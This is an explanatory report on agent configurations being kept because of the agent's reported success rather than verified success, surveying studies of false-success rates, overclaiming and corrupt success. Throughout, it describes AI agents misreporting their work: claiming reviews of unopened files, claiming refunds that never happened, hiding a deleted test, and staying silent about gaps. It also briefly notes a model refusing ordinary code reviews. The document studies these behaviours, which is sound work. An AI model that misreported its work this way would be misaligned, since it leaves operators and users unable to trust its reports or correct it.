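# Selecting AI agent configurations by reported rather than verified success

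## How agent configurations are kept or dropped, and on what evidence

A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text) connected to a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. The cycle of requests and results repeats until the task counts as finished. People use agents to write software, answer customers, prepare insurance approvals and control robots. An agent usually ends a task with a short account of what it did. Whoever runs the agent then has to decide whether to keep it as it is, change it or stop using it.

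Selection by reported success means keeping or dropping a configuration based on the agent's account, or some other easily obtained sign, without separately checking whether the work got done. Agents sometimes report success on tasks they failed. Operators who keep the configurations that look best may therefore end up with ones that overstate their results, even though no one designed them to.

### What an operator can change

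*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and Σ is everything around the model: its instructions, memory, tools and the control logic that connects them. Changing θ requires training, which is slow and expensive. Changing Σ requires editing a text file or a program, and the operator can usually undo the edit. Neither term includes the working state of a task in progress, such as intermediate plans, because the agent normally discards it when the task ends, and retention concerns only what carries over from one task to the next.

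Ren and colleagues call the whole of Σ the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, uses the word more narrowly for the program that runs the loop, also known as a harness. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on. A configuration is the bundle of model, instructions, tools, scaffold, and stored skills and memory that an operator keeps or drops as a unit. The operator may be a person, a team or an automated process.

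In software work, an agent's instructions are often in a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A skill is a reusable procedure. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its packaged form as a folder containing a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts. The SKILL.md file holds a name, a description and instructions. The scaffold shows the model the name and description and loads the rest only when the model needs it.

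Wang and colleagues measured the effects of small edits to such files by comparing old and new versions of real skills on requests where a newly added rule applied. Adding the rule raised compliance in single answers by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 models. When agents carried out whole tasks, final correctness rose by about 10 points, as rated by judges who did not know which version was in use. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models and settings, but it suggests that an edit can change visible behavior much more than it changes results.

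Most operators configure their agents without training the underlying model. Of the 20 deployed agents that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined in depth, 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Among 53 deployed systems in its survey, 34% used prompts written by hand and another 45% used prompts that people wrote with a language model's help. Only 9% used an automatic prompt optimizer.

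### Forms of retention

Retention is keeping, reusing or copying a configuration, or part of one, because it seemed to succeed. In the simplest case, a developer adds a line to an instruction file, sees the agent get through the next task, and leaves the line in. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring such files, describes the usual judge of an instruction as "someone who watched it work once". One success is weak evidence because a model's output is partly random, so an agent given the same task twice may succeed the first time and fail the second. Developers may then revise the text very little. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 GitHub repositories and found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analyzed.

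Teams also copy skills from one another. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills on GitHub, 50.5% of the files are byte-for-byte copies of another file. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructed who copied from whom across 2,193,119 adoptions. A few repositories were the source of almost all copies, and repositories that had already been copied attracted more copying. Adopters copied whole catalogs far more often than single skills, so a weak skill can spread alongside better ones. One web-design skill reached 972 adopters over 12 generations of copies. Little in this process tests whether a skill works. According to *@skills* (2026), the dominant registry ranks skills by number of installs.

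A program can instead decide which configurations to keep. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) summarizes research in which software searches over code, prompts, tools and workflows. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps a growing archive of coding agents that have edited themselves. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe a more modest version from everyday engineering, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own standing instructions until a failing test passes, while the remaining tests check that nothing else has broken.

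Agents can also save skills for themselves. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, treats verification as the step that selects which candidate skills enter the library. Verification typically fails by admitting skills that look plausible but are wrong, or skills that exploit the verifier.

Developers usually don't state their rule for keeping a line in a configuration, but *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical thresholds for keeping a skill. The paper's system practices in a simulator on tasks it invents, writes programs to control a robot, and saves reusable pieces of the programs that worked as skills. A new skill starts as "experimental". It becomes "verified" after at least three uses with a success rate of at least 50%, and the planner then sees it ahead of the others. It becomes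 "deprecated" after at least ten uses with a success rate of at most 20%, and the system then hides it from future planning.

Promotion and retirement therefore depend on what counts as a success. A component called the goal verifier checks the state of the environment where the simulator offers a suitable condition, and otherwise relies on a custom check or a visual judgment. For example, a hypothetical skill that truly works 20% of the time, with each use independent, would have a 10% chance of meeting the promotion test at its third use and a 68% chance of meeting the retirement test at its tenth if the verifier were perfect. If the verifier passed 40% of the failures, the skill would appear to work 52% of the time, and the two chances would be 53% and 4%. The skills in the real library were evidently much better than this, since a different agent's success rate in a different simulator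 rose by 8.9 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues gave it those skills.

*Homer* (2026), a system that answers questions about long videos, bans a skill once that skill's success rate falls below a running baseline. If inflated scores raise the baseline, every skill whose failures are visible becomes more likely to be banned.

### Kinds of evidence

Anthropic distinguishes a task's transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write in the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The kinds of evidence below are ordered from farthest from the outcome to closest.

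| Evidence | Cost to the operator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: the agent's own statement | None; it arrives with the work | Any failure the agent did not notice or did not mention |
| Logs: the record of commands and responses | Little to store, much time to read | Steps that ran without having the intended effect |
| Visible tests: checks the agent can see and run | Effort to write, then seconds per run | Whatever the tests do not cover; work fitted to the tests alone |
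| AI judge: a second model's verdict | A model call per task, plus calibration against people | Evidence outside the material it receives; its verdicts also vary between runs |
| Independent check of the end state | Access to the system, a definition of the right result, often an expert's time | Effects outside the state it inspects; good solutions nobody foresaw |

This ranking is approximate. A visible test that queries the reservations database comes close to an independent check, while one that looks for a word in the output is little better than a self-report. Where human review ranks depends on what the reviewer examines. An expert who opens the database checks the end state, but one who reads only the summary learns only what the agent wrote. AI judges have a similar weakness. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that an ordinary AI judge scores a fixed set of material and cannot gather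 decisive evidence that is missing from it. Even a check of the end state can be wrong. Anthropic reports that in one flight-booking test, its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution, but failed the evaluation as written.

How well a configuration can be checked also depends on what the operator keeps. Li observes that executable code can be tested and tried out, whereas lessons in ordinary language depend on weaker evidence, from a judge or from later performance. Instruction files consist largely of such lessons.

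Operators mix these kinds of evidence. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their methods relied on people, 52% on AI judges and 42% on rule-based checks, with some using more than one. The 74% includes experts, operators and end users, so it doesn't show how many of them checked anything beyond the agent's own account. Fifteen of the 20 case studies used no benchmark (a set of tasks with known right answers). Most lacked any quick automatic signal; the mistakes of an AI agent handling insurance, for example, may surface only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals.

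Informal checks have some value as evidence. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners whose methods ranged from informal "vibe checks" to systematic evaluation, and they defend the informal methods as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies. Anthropic acknowledges that teams starting out get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition, partly because early changes tend to have large effects. A quick look is enough to tell a working agent from a broken one. Informal checks are a problem when choosing between configurations that all work tolerably well, because a modest difference in appearance can decide the choice.

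### Selection without intent

Suppose a developer tries two instruction files on the same ten tasks, and the agent completes six under each. With the first file, the agent runs every test and lists what still fails. With the second, it stops early and writes a confident summary, and the developer misses two of the four failures. The developer counts six successes for the first file and eight for the second, so the second is kept, used on the next task, and passed on to anyone who copies it. Whatever causes a configuration to be kept becomes more common, so instructions that hide failures can spread even though the developer wanted working software and the model need not have aimed at anything.

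*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on forums for AI alignment research, states this principle in general form. It concerns "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behavior that causes the pattern to be selected. In the post's main example, a coding agent earns reward for each test passed, plus a score from another model. A tendency to write correct code does well, but a tendency to also satisfy the faulty tests and please the scoring model does better. The post uses motivations only to predict behavior and makes no claim about mechanisms inside the model.

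A tendency can also spread by producing something that is only correlated with selection. If developers, on average, deploy the models they praise, a tendency to win praise will typically gain influence, even though the praise does not cause the deployment. But the correlation has to hold when the model acts to increase the correlated quantity. For example, the reward recorded in a log file tracks the reward used in training, but a model that only overwrote the log would gain nothing, because the log is not used in training. If an operator instead decides which configuration to keep by reading the log, overwriting it can change the decision.

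*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* deals mainly with training. A footnote extends its account to developers' impressions of a model's usefulness and to patterns that spread through memory banks and shared context, which is close to retention as described above. Applying the account to whole configurations extends it slightly further. According to the post, selection also can't explain everything, because it can only favor behavior that occurs. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

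### The argument and its threshold

Applied to agents, the principle gives an argument with five premises:

1. Agents' reports diverge from outcomes, so that some failed tasks come back as successes.
2. Cheap checks, such as visible tests, logs and AI judges, do not close the divergence.
3. Configurations differ in how much they overstate.
4. The difference carries forward: a configuration that overstated before retention goes on doing so afterwards, and so do its copies.
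5. Exposure is too rare, or costs the configuration too little, to offset the advantage.

If all five hold, retention by apparent success raises the share of configurations that overstate what they accomplish.

The third premise is that configurations differ in the share of their failures they pass off as successes. If that share were the same for all of them, operators would overestimate every agent but still rank them correctly. The fourth is that this tendency persists, since a configuration that passed off a failure once by chance has no lasting advantage. Copying practices lend the fourth premise some support. Seddik found that only 20.9% of skill copies followed a later edit of their source, so when someone corrects a fault at the source, it remains in most copies.

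The evidence on the fifth premise is mixed. Many operators watch their agents closely. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of the deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. Some automated systems can also reverse a decision. Li describes one that withdraws a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%, though this helps only if the measure of success is sound. But the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed often could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model. If nobody traces a false claim to the configuration that produced it, the claim does not count against that configuration.

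Even if all five premises hold, an operator will not necessarily choose a configuration that overstates its success over a more capable one. Apparent success is the number of tasks completed plus the number of failures that pass as successes, and a more capable configuration has fewer failures to pass off. Suppose one configuration completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports its 30 failures, while another completes only 60. If 10 of the second configuration's 40 failures pass as successes, the two appear equal. If more than 10 do, an operator who goes by appearances prefers the second. The question for real agents is how far reported and verified results must diverge before retention favors the configuration that misrepresents its work. The answer depends on how much the configurations differ in ability and on the chance that someone catches a false claim in time.

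## What counts as overstated success

The example of the two configurations relied on two facts about each task: whether the agent did it, and whether it looked done to the operator. Sorting tasks by both facts gives four possible outcomes, shown here for the weaker configuration when 10 of its failures pass as successes:

| | Reported done | Reported not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 60 | 0 | 60 |
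| Not done | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The verified success rate, p, is the share of tasks the agent in fact did, established without relying on its account. Here p = 60/100 = 0.60. The false-success rate, r, is the share of failures that the operator's measure counts as successes, so r = 10/40 = 0.25. The apparent success rate, s, is the share of all tasks that look successful, 70/100. It has two parts: the tasks done, p, and a fraction r of the remaining 1 − p. Therefore

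s = p + (1 − p)r = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

The gap, g, is the difference between apparent and verified success:

g = s − p = (1 − p)r = 0.10.

A small gap can reflect few failures rather than accurate reports. A configuration with the same r of 0.25 that completes 90 tasks has a gap of only 0.025. r also differs from the chance that a given report of success is false, which is 10/70, or about 14%, in the table. And r depends on how the operator checks as well as on the configuration. Of the 40 failures, 10 may pass if the operator reads summaries, but perhaps only 2 if the operator runs a good set of hidden tests.

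### Successes that go unreported

The formula assumes that real successes never look like failures, which is why one cell of the table holds a zero. To drop the assumption, let m be the share of real successes that the operator's measure counts as failures. Then

s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r, and g = (1 − p)r − pm.

Unreported successes offset false reports of success. If the configuration in the table also failed to report 6 of its 60 successes, m would be 0.10, s would fall to 0.64, and the gap would fall to 0.04. With more than 10 unreported successes, the operator would underestimate the configuration's success rate.

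*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI judges. A judge that passes 30% of wrong answers (r) and rejects 10% of right ones (m) overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. An operator who knows both error rates can calculate the verified rate p from the apparent rate s as p = (s − r)/(1 − r − m), provided that r and m add up to less than 1. Estimating the error rates requires a sample of independently checked tasks.

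*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a desktop computer agent that show how much the assumption matters. The agent solved 290 of 361 tasks, a verified success rate of 80.3%. It claimed success on 64 of its 71 failures and made no such claim on 23 of the tasks it solved. Counting every claim as a success and every missing claim as a failure gives an apparent success rate of 91.7%, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The simple formula would give a gap of 17.7 points, which is too large but in the right direction. With these error rates, the gap would reach zero only if the agent solved about 92% of its tasks.

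The simplification is therefore reasonable for agents that almost always report their successes. It works badly for a cautious configuration that hedges about finished work, because an operator who relies on reported success will underrate it.

### Four kinds of overstatement

People often confuse four things that can make an agent's work look better than it is. They differ in whether the agent's report or the operator's check is at fault.

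| Overstatement | The report | The check |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about the outcome | Wrong | Right, if it inspects the end state |
| False claim about the work done | Wrong | Often right about the outcome, but blind to how the agent got there |
| Silence about a gap | Incomplete, though every sentence may be true | Right only if it covers the missing part |
| Work that passes a check without meeting the request | Wrong if it claims more than the check established | Wrong |

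*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of a false claim about the outcome. An airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success. In an honest failure, the agent instead admits that it cannot do the task or transfers the customer to a person.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks, to test whether agents make false claims about the work they did. They compare the agent's final response with the transcript of its actions. An agent that reports reviewing a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if its conclusions are correct. The test is lenient, since a single line found only in that file is enough to count the file as opened. In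 a security audit, reading the files is the task itself, so an unread file also leaves the task unfinished. In other tasks, a false claim may not affect the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14. The files existed, but the correct total was 10.

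An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. Smyth and colleagues record an omission when an agent leaves files unread without saying so and without claiming a full review. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of working with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models, describes a similar case. An AI had built a set of test questions, some of which gave away part of the answer. When asked to show some of the data, it displayed a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

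Work can also pass a real check and still not be what the user asked for. In another session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a different branch, so the changes never reached it. The report was false, and the tests did not check whether the pull request had been updated. If the agent had reported only that 225 tests passed, the report would have been true, but it would have been a mistake to treat the tests as proof of the update.

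Yang and colleagues classified 339 such claims and found that 69% overstated what the work had accomplished. The others misreported observations, credited work to the wrong place or gave faulty technical explanations. All 339 came from cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded, so the proportions apply only to errors that somebody noticed.

An agent overclaims when it reports work or results that the transcript or the final state of the environment contradicts, whatever its intent. It therefore doesn't overclaim by leaving a gap unmentioned, or by accurately describing work that passes a weak check. Unlike overclaiming, the false-success rate includes every failed task that the operator counts as done, whatever caused the mistake, and excludes false claims about tasks that succeeded.

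### Hard cases

Suppose an agent misreads a "request received" page as a confirmation and reports in good faith that it has completed a booking. The task failed but looks done, so this case raises r. The agent has also overclaimed, because the page in its transcript contradicts the report.

A false success report is harder to classify when the agent correctly reads evidence that is itself false. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged response indicating success. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Smyth and colleagues would not call this overclaiming, because they test a claim only against evidence the agent already had. The broader definition does count it, since the order's status contradicts the report, and the report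 raises r under either definition.

A summary can be true and still leave the wrong impression. Redwood Research describes an AI that had to merge several attempts at a problem, one of which had cheated to get a better score. Its summary had enough detail for a close reader to infer the cheating, but didn't state it explicitly. Such a summary is not overclaiming, because nothing in the record contradicts it. Whether the cheating attempt adds to r depends on the reader, since a hurried operator might count it as a success when a careful one would count it as a failure.

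An agent may also reach the right end state by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service that scores mainly the final result. An AI judge examined each run for six kinds of fault, such as disallowed actions, invented policies and claims of actions the agent never took. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting, had at least one fault. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% by the benchmark's own count. When faulty runs no longer counted as successes, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%.

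Cao and colleagues inspected all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94–95% of them. This check could catch false alarms but not faults missed by the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. The term covers more than rule-breaking. Disallowed actions made up only 24–35% of the faults in the airline cases, and many of the rest were false statements to the customer.

The size of the problem also depends on which rules matter. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a related benchmark broke at least one procedural rule. One such rule forbade sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and breaking it often makes no difference to the customer.

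Advani treats false success and corrupt success as separate populations because the end state is wrong in one and right in the other. This distinction holds only if the end state alone defines the task. If following the rules is part of the request, a corrupt success is a failure that passes the benchmark's check. For Mistral-Large-3 on the retail tasks, p would then be 0.16 and s 0.68, giving an r of 0.62. The formula works with either definition of "done", but an operator has to choose one before comparing configurations.

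A report that was true when the agent made it is not overclaiming, even if it later becomes false. For example, an agent might correctly report that all tests pass, an hour before a colleague's change breaks them. An operator who verifies the work a week later may still record a false success, and so underestimate p and overestimate r. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using later checks only where they concern the same state as the original claim. One of their cases looks similar but is a real overclaim. An agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version, so the report was already false when the agent made it.

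### Why the definition leaves out intent

Including intent in the definition of overstated success would not help predict which configurations an operator keeps. If two configurations fail the same task and both report "All tests pass", one because of a misreading and the other because it was trying to look successful, an operator who decides by reports has the same reason to keep each. Including intent would also make overclaiming much harder to measure, because a transcript shows whether an agent opened a file but rarely shows why it reported otherwise.

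Sometimes an agent's configuration leads it to overstate success. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues studied had a first stage that screened out impossible tasks, and the prompt for the stage that did the work said not to second-guess that screening. On four of the seven impossible tasks that got through, the agent correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task could not be done, but then deferred to the screening. Classifying this as an honest mistake or a lie would leave out the instruction that helped produce it.

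The evidence on motive is inconclusive. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed breakdowns in 20,574 real coding sessions. About 48% of the cause labels for inaccurate self-reporting were "cannot determine". The other labels, such as acting before gathering enough information, describe what went wrong in the work, not what the agent intended. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but they did not study agents trying to evade a monitor.

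Redwood Research reports no clear, obviously intentional lies from Anthropic's models. It suggests instead that training has left them with a loose set of habits that make work look successful. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on training that failed to separate doing the work from reporting it done. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports of unfinished work. Or models may always have finished the easy training tasks they reported as done, so a model could learn to aim for the report and still behave correctly until the work became difficult. Their experiments test neither explanation.

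Motive still matters after retention, because two configurations with the same r may respond quite differently when the operator tightens the check. An agent that misreads an ambiguous page should improve when the page becomes clearer, while one that aims to look successful may find whatever the next check misses.

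## How often agents' own reports overstate what was done

To estimate the false-success rate r, a researcher needs a set of tasks independently known to have failed and a record of what the agent reported about each. Benchmarks with a checkable end state provide both. Sessions with real developers usually leave only a transcript and a report, because nobody can restore the project to its earlier state and test it. Researchers measured overstatement in both settings in 2026, and their headline figures range from about 2% to about 80%.

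### Customer-service and app tasks checked against a database

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. By that standard, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

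Advani then searched the closing message of every failed run for phrases that claimed success, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that admitted failure, such as "I cannot". A run with only the first kind counted as a false success, a run with only the second as an honest failure, and a run with both or neither as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes (35.6% of failures), 753 honest failures (43.5%) and 361 ambiguous runs (20.9%). A human reader confirmed 183 of 200 labels in a sample that left out the ambiguous runs.

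Because the denominator is failures, the share of false successes estimates r for an operator who reads only the closing message. Combined with the verified success rate, it gives the apparent success rate and the gap:

| Domain | Runs | Verified (p) | False-success rate (r) | Apparent (s) | Gap (g), points | Gap if ambiguous runs look successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 78.1% | 45% | 88.0% | 9.8 | 13.6 |
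| Retail | 4,029 | 77.8% | 47% | 88.2% | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 89.1% | 3% | 89.5% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| All | 9,876 | 82.5% | 36% | 88.7% | 6.2 | 9.9 |

The agents did 11 points better in telecom than in retail, but their performance looked about equal in all three domains when judged by their closing messages.

Advani counts ambiguous runs as failures but not as false successes. The main columns therefore treat each one as a failure that the operator notices, while the last column treats them all as failures that the operator mistakes for successes. The table also assumes that the operator recognizes every real success, since Advani classified messages only from failed runs.

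The telecom result may arise because the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem has gone away, so a false report is less likely to go uncorrected until the end of the conversation. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the database. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of its type in tau2-bench, produced just 15 false successes, and differs from the other domains in other ways.

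The rate of false success claims varied even more by model than by domain. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The two Anthropic models were at about 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at about 40–50%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in its failed runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These rates pool the three domains, so a model whose failures were mostly in telecom would have a lower rate than it would on retail tasks alone.

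Inferring a claim of success from an agent's wording leaves some doubt about what the agent meant. Advani therefore repeated the measurement on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field instead of writing a closing message. Advani excluded two scaffolds that never recorded a failure and all runs that recorded no status. Of the remaining 1,879 failures, agents had recorded 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in between. All four models are several generations old.

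Leaving out runs that stopped without recording a status raises the estimate of overstatement considerably. Under the two scaffolds that Advani kept, agents recorded success 2,014 times and failure 454 times. All the recorded failures were real, but only 589 of the recorded successes were. Among runs with a status, agents reported success in 82%, but only about 24% were verified successes, a gap of 58 points. Another 1,042 runs stopped without recording a status. If an operator counts those as failures, r, the share of failed runs reported as successes, drops from 76% to 49%, and the gap drops to 41 points.

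On AppWorld, r fell as tasks became harder, from 88.2% at the easiest level to 70.1% at the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made fewer calls to the apps (23 on average) than agents that admitted failure (37). The lower r on hard tasks does not imply a smaller gap, because agents fail those tasks more often.

### File reviews checked against the transcript

OverclaimBench, from Smyth and colleagues, concerns work that an agent could have done but skipped. In each of its five scenarios, an agent reviews a collection of files: a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs, the code of a billing service, an infrastructure configuration, or a payments service awaiting release. The tools work, no files are missing, and all the files in a scenario fit within each model's context window. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review,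 without encouraging shortcuts or rewarding a claim of completeness.

Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Eight proprietary models worked in their own vendors' command-line tools, and four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews on safety grounds, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the transcript to identify which files' contents had reached the agent. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final response and saved report with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had disclosed that it had not opened them.

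Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these, they falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they did not mention the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of response misleading. Together, the two kinds account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

If the task is to open every requested file, the share of misleading responses is an estimate of r for an operator who assumes a review is complete unless told otherwise. The apparent rates below follow from that assumption:

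| Model | Opened every file (p) | Misleading, among incomplete reviews (r) | Looked complete (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 87% |
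| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 92% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 85% |

An operator who ranked these agents by their reports would prefer GPT-5.6-luna to Claude Fable 5, even though Fable 5 opened every file more than twice as often. Claude Opus 5 would come last, although it completed more reviews than half of the other agents. No real operator made this choice, and opening files is only part of a good review. Still, the differences in r were large enough to reverse a 25-point difference in verified success.

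Agents also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 always either claimed completeness or admitted the gap. If only explicit claims of completeness counted as overclaiming, Grok-4.6 would have the best record of the 12 agents.

To see whether skipped files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The missed defects came from the skipped reading, not the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that more checking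 was needed.

In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to subagents, which are additional agents that the main one starts. Requiring delegation raised the share of complete reviews in both model families, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. An operator who required delegation would thus get more work done but, with the Claude models, also a higher r.

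The 80.4% figure is a poor guide to ordinary agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Five scenarios is also a small sample, however many times each model repeats them. But the test's one-line rule is too lenient. Of the runs that passed under it, 17.8% had read less than half of the text, so a stricter standard of completion would lower p further.

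### Reports in real developer sessions

Three studies of real work draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to have them logged. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed a release with 5,851 sessions, 83% of them from Claude Code, across 205 code repositories. Because the studies share this source, they can't independently confirm one another. But differences between their figures are more likely to come from what they counted than from which agents they observed.

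Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and commands that preceded it, and another checked the annotations. The team counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

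Those figures cover false statements of every size. Yang and colleagues sorted their separate set of 339 conceded claims into 11 subtypes. The most common, at 32.4%, was claiming that work was complete when a required part was missing. Another 20.9% said the code would behave a certain way under a condition it did not handle. In one session, an agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the interface still requested only 100. A further 16.5% treated an intermediate result as proof that everything worked. For example, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

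The other eight subtypes are less common, and some, such as a wrong count of files, matter little to an operator.

Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after a user objected. Across 286 cases, resolving the objection took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pull the averages up. The recorded time excludes the pauses before a user's next message, so it misses most of the developer's own effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. These results only weakly support the premise that configurations are penalized too little when users catch an overstated report. The typical interruption was short, but users were plainly annoyed, and the researchers did not record whether they changed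 their configuration afterwards.

The same study includes a detector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the preceding records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector's published accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful. That is lower than the share of affected reports because a report usually contains several claims, and one unfaithful claim is enough for it to count as affected.

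The research organization Transluce reports a much smaller figure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge with a detailed rubric to look for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. The published rates cover only severe cases, where the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then told the user that the integration tests had been converted.

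The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The usual summary of "around 2%" describes only the SWE-chat sessions, not all of the study's about 8,600 sessions. Pooling the two collections gives roughly 1%. Zhang designed the rubric to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the figures are more credible as minimums than as complete counts. Zhang also warns against using the results to compare models, because different models worked on different, non-random parts of the data.

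Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's activity its final summary conveys by matching each claim in the summary to at most one entry in the log of commands and file edits. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a summary and a log, the summary mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the summary scored 0.20 when it tried to list the types of action taken, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

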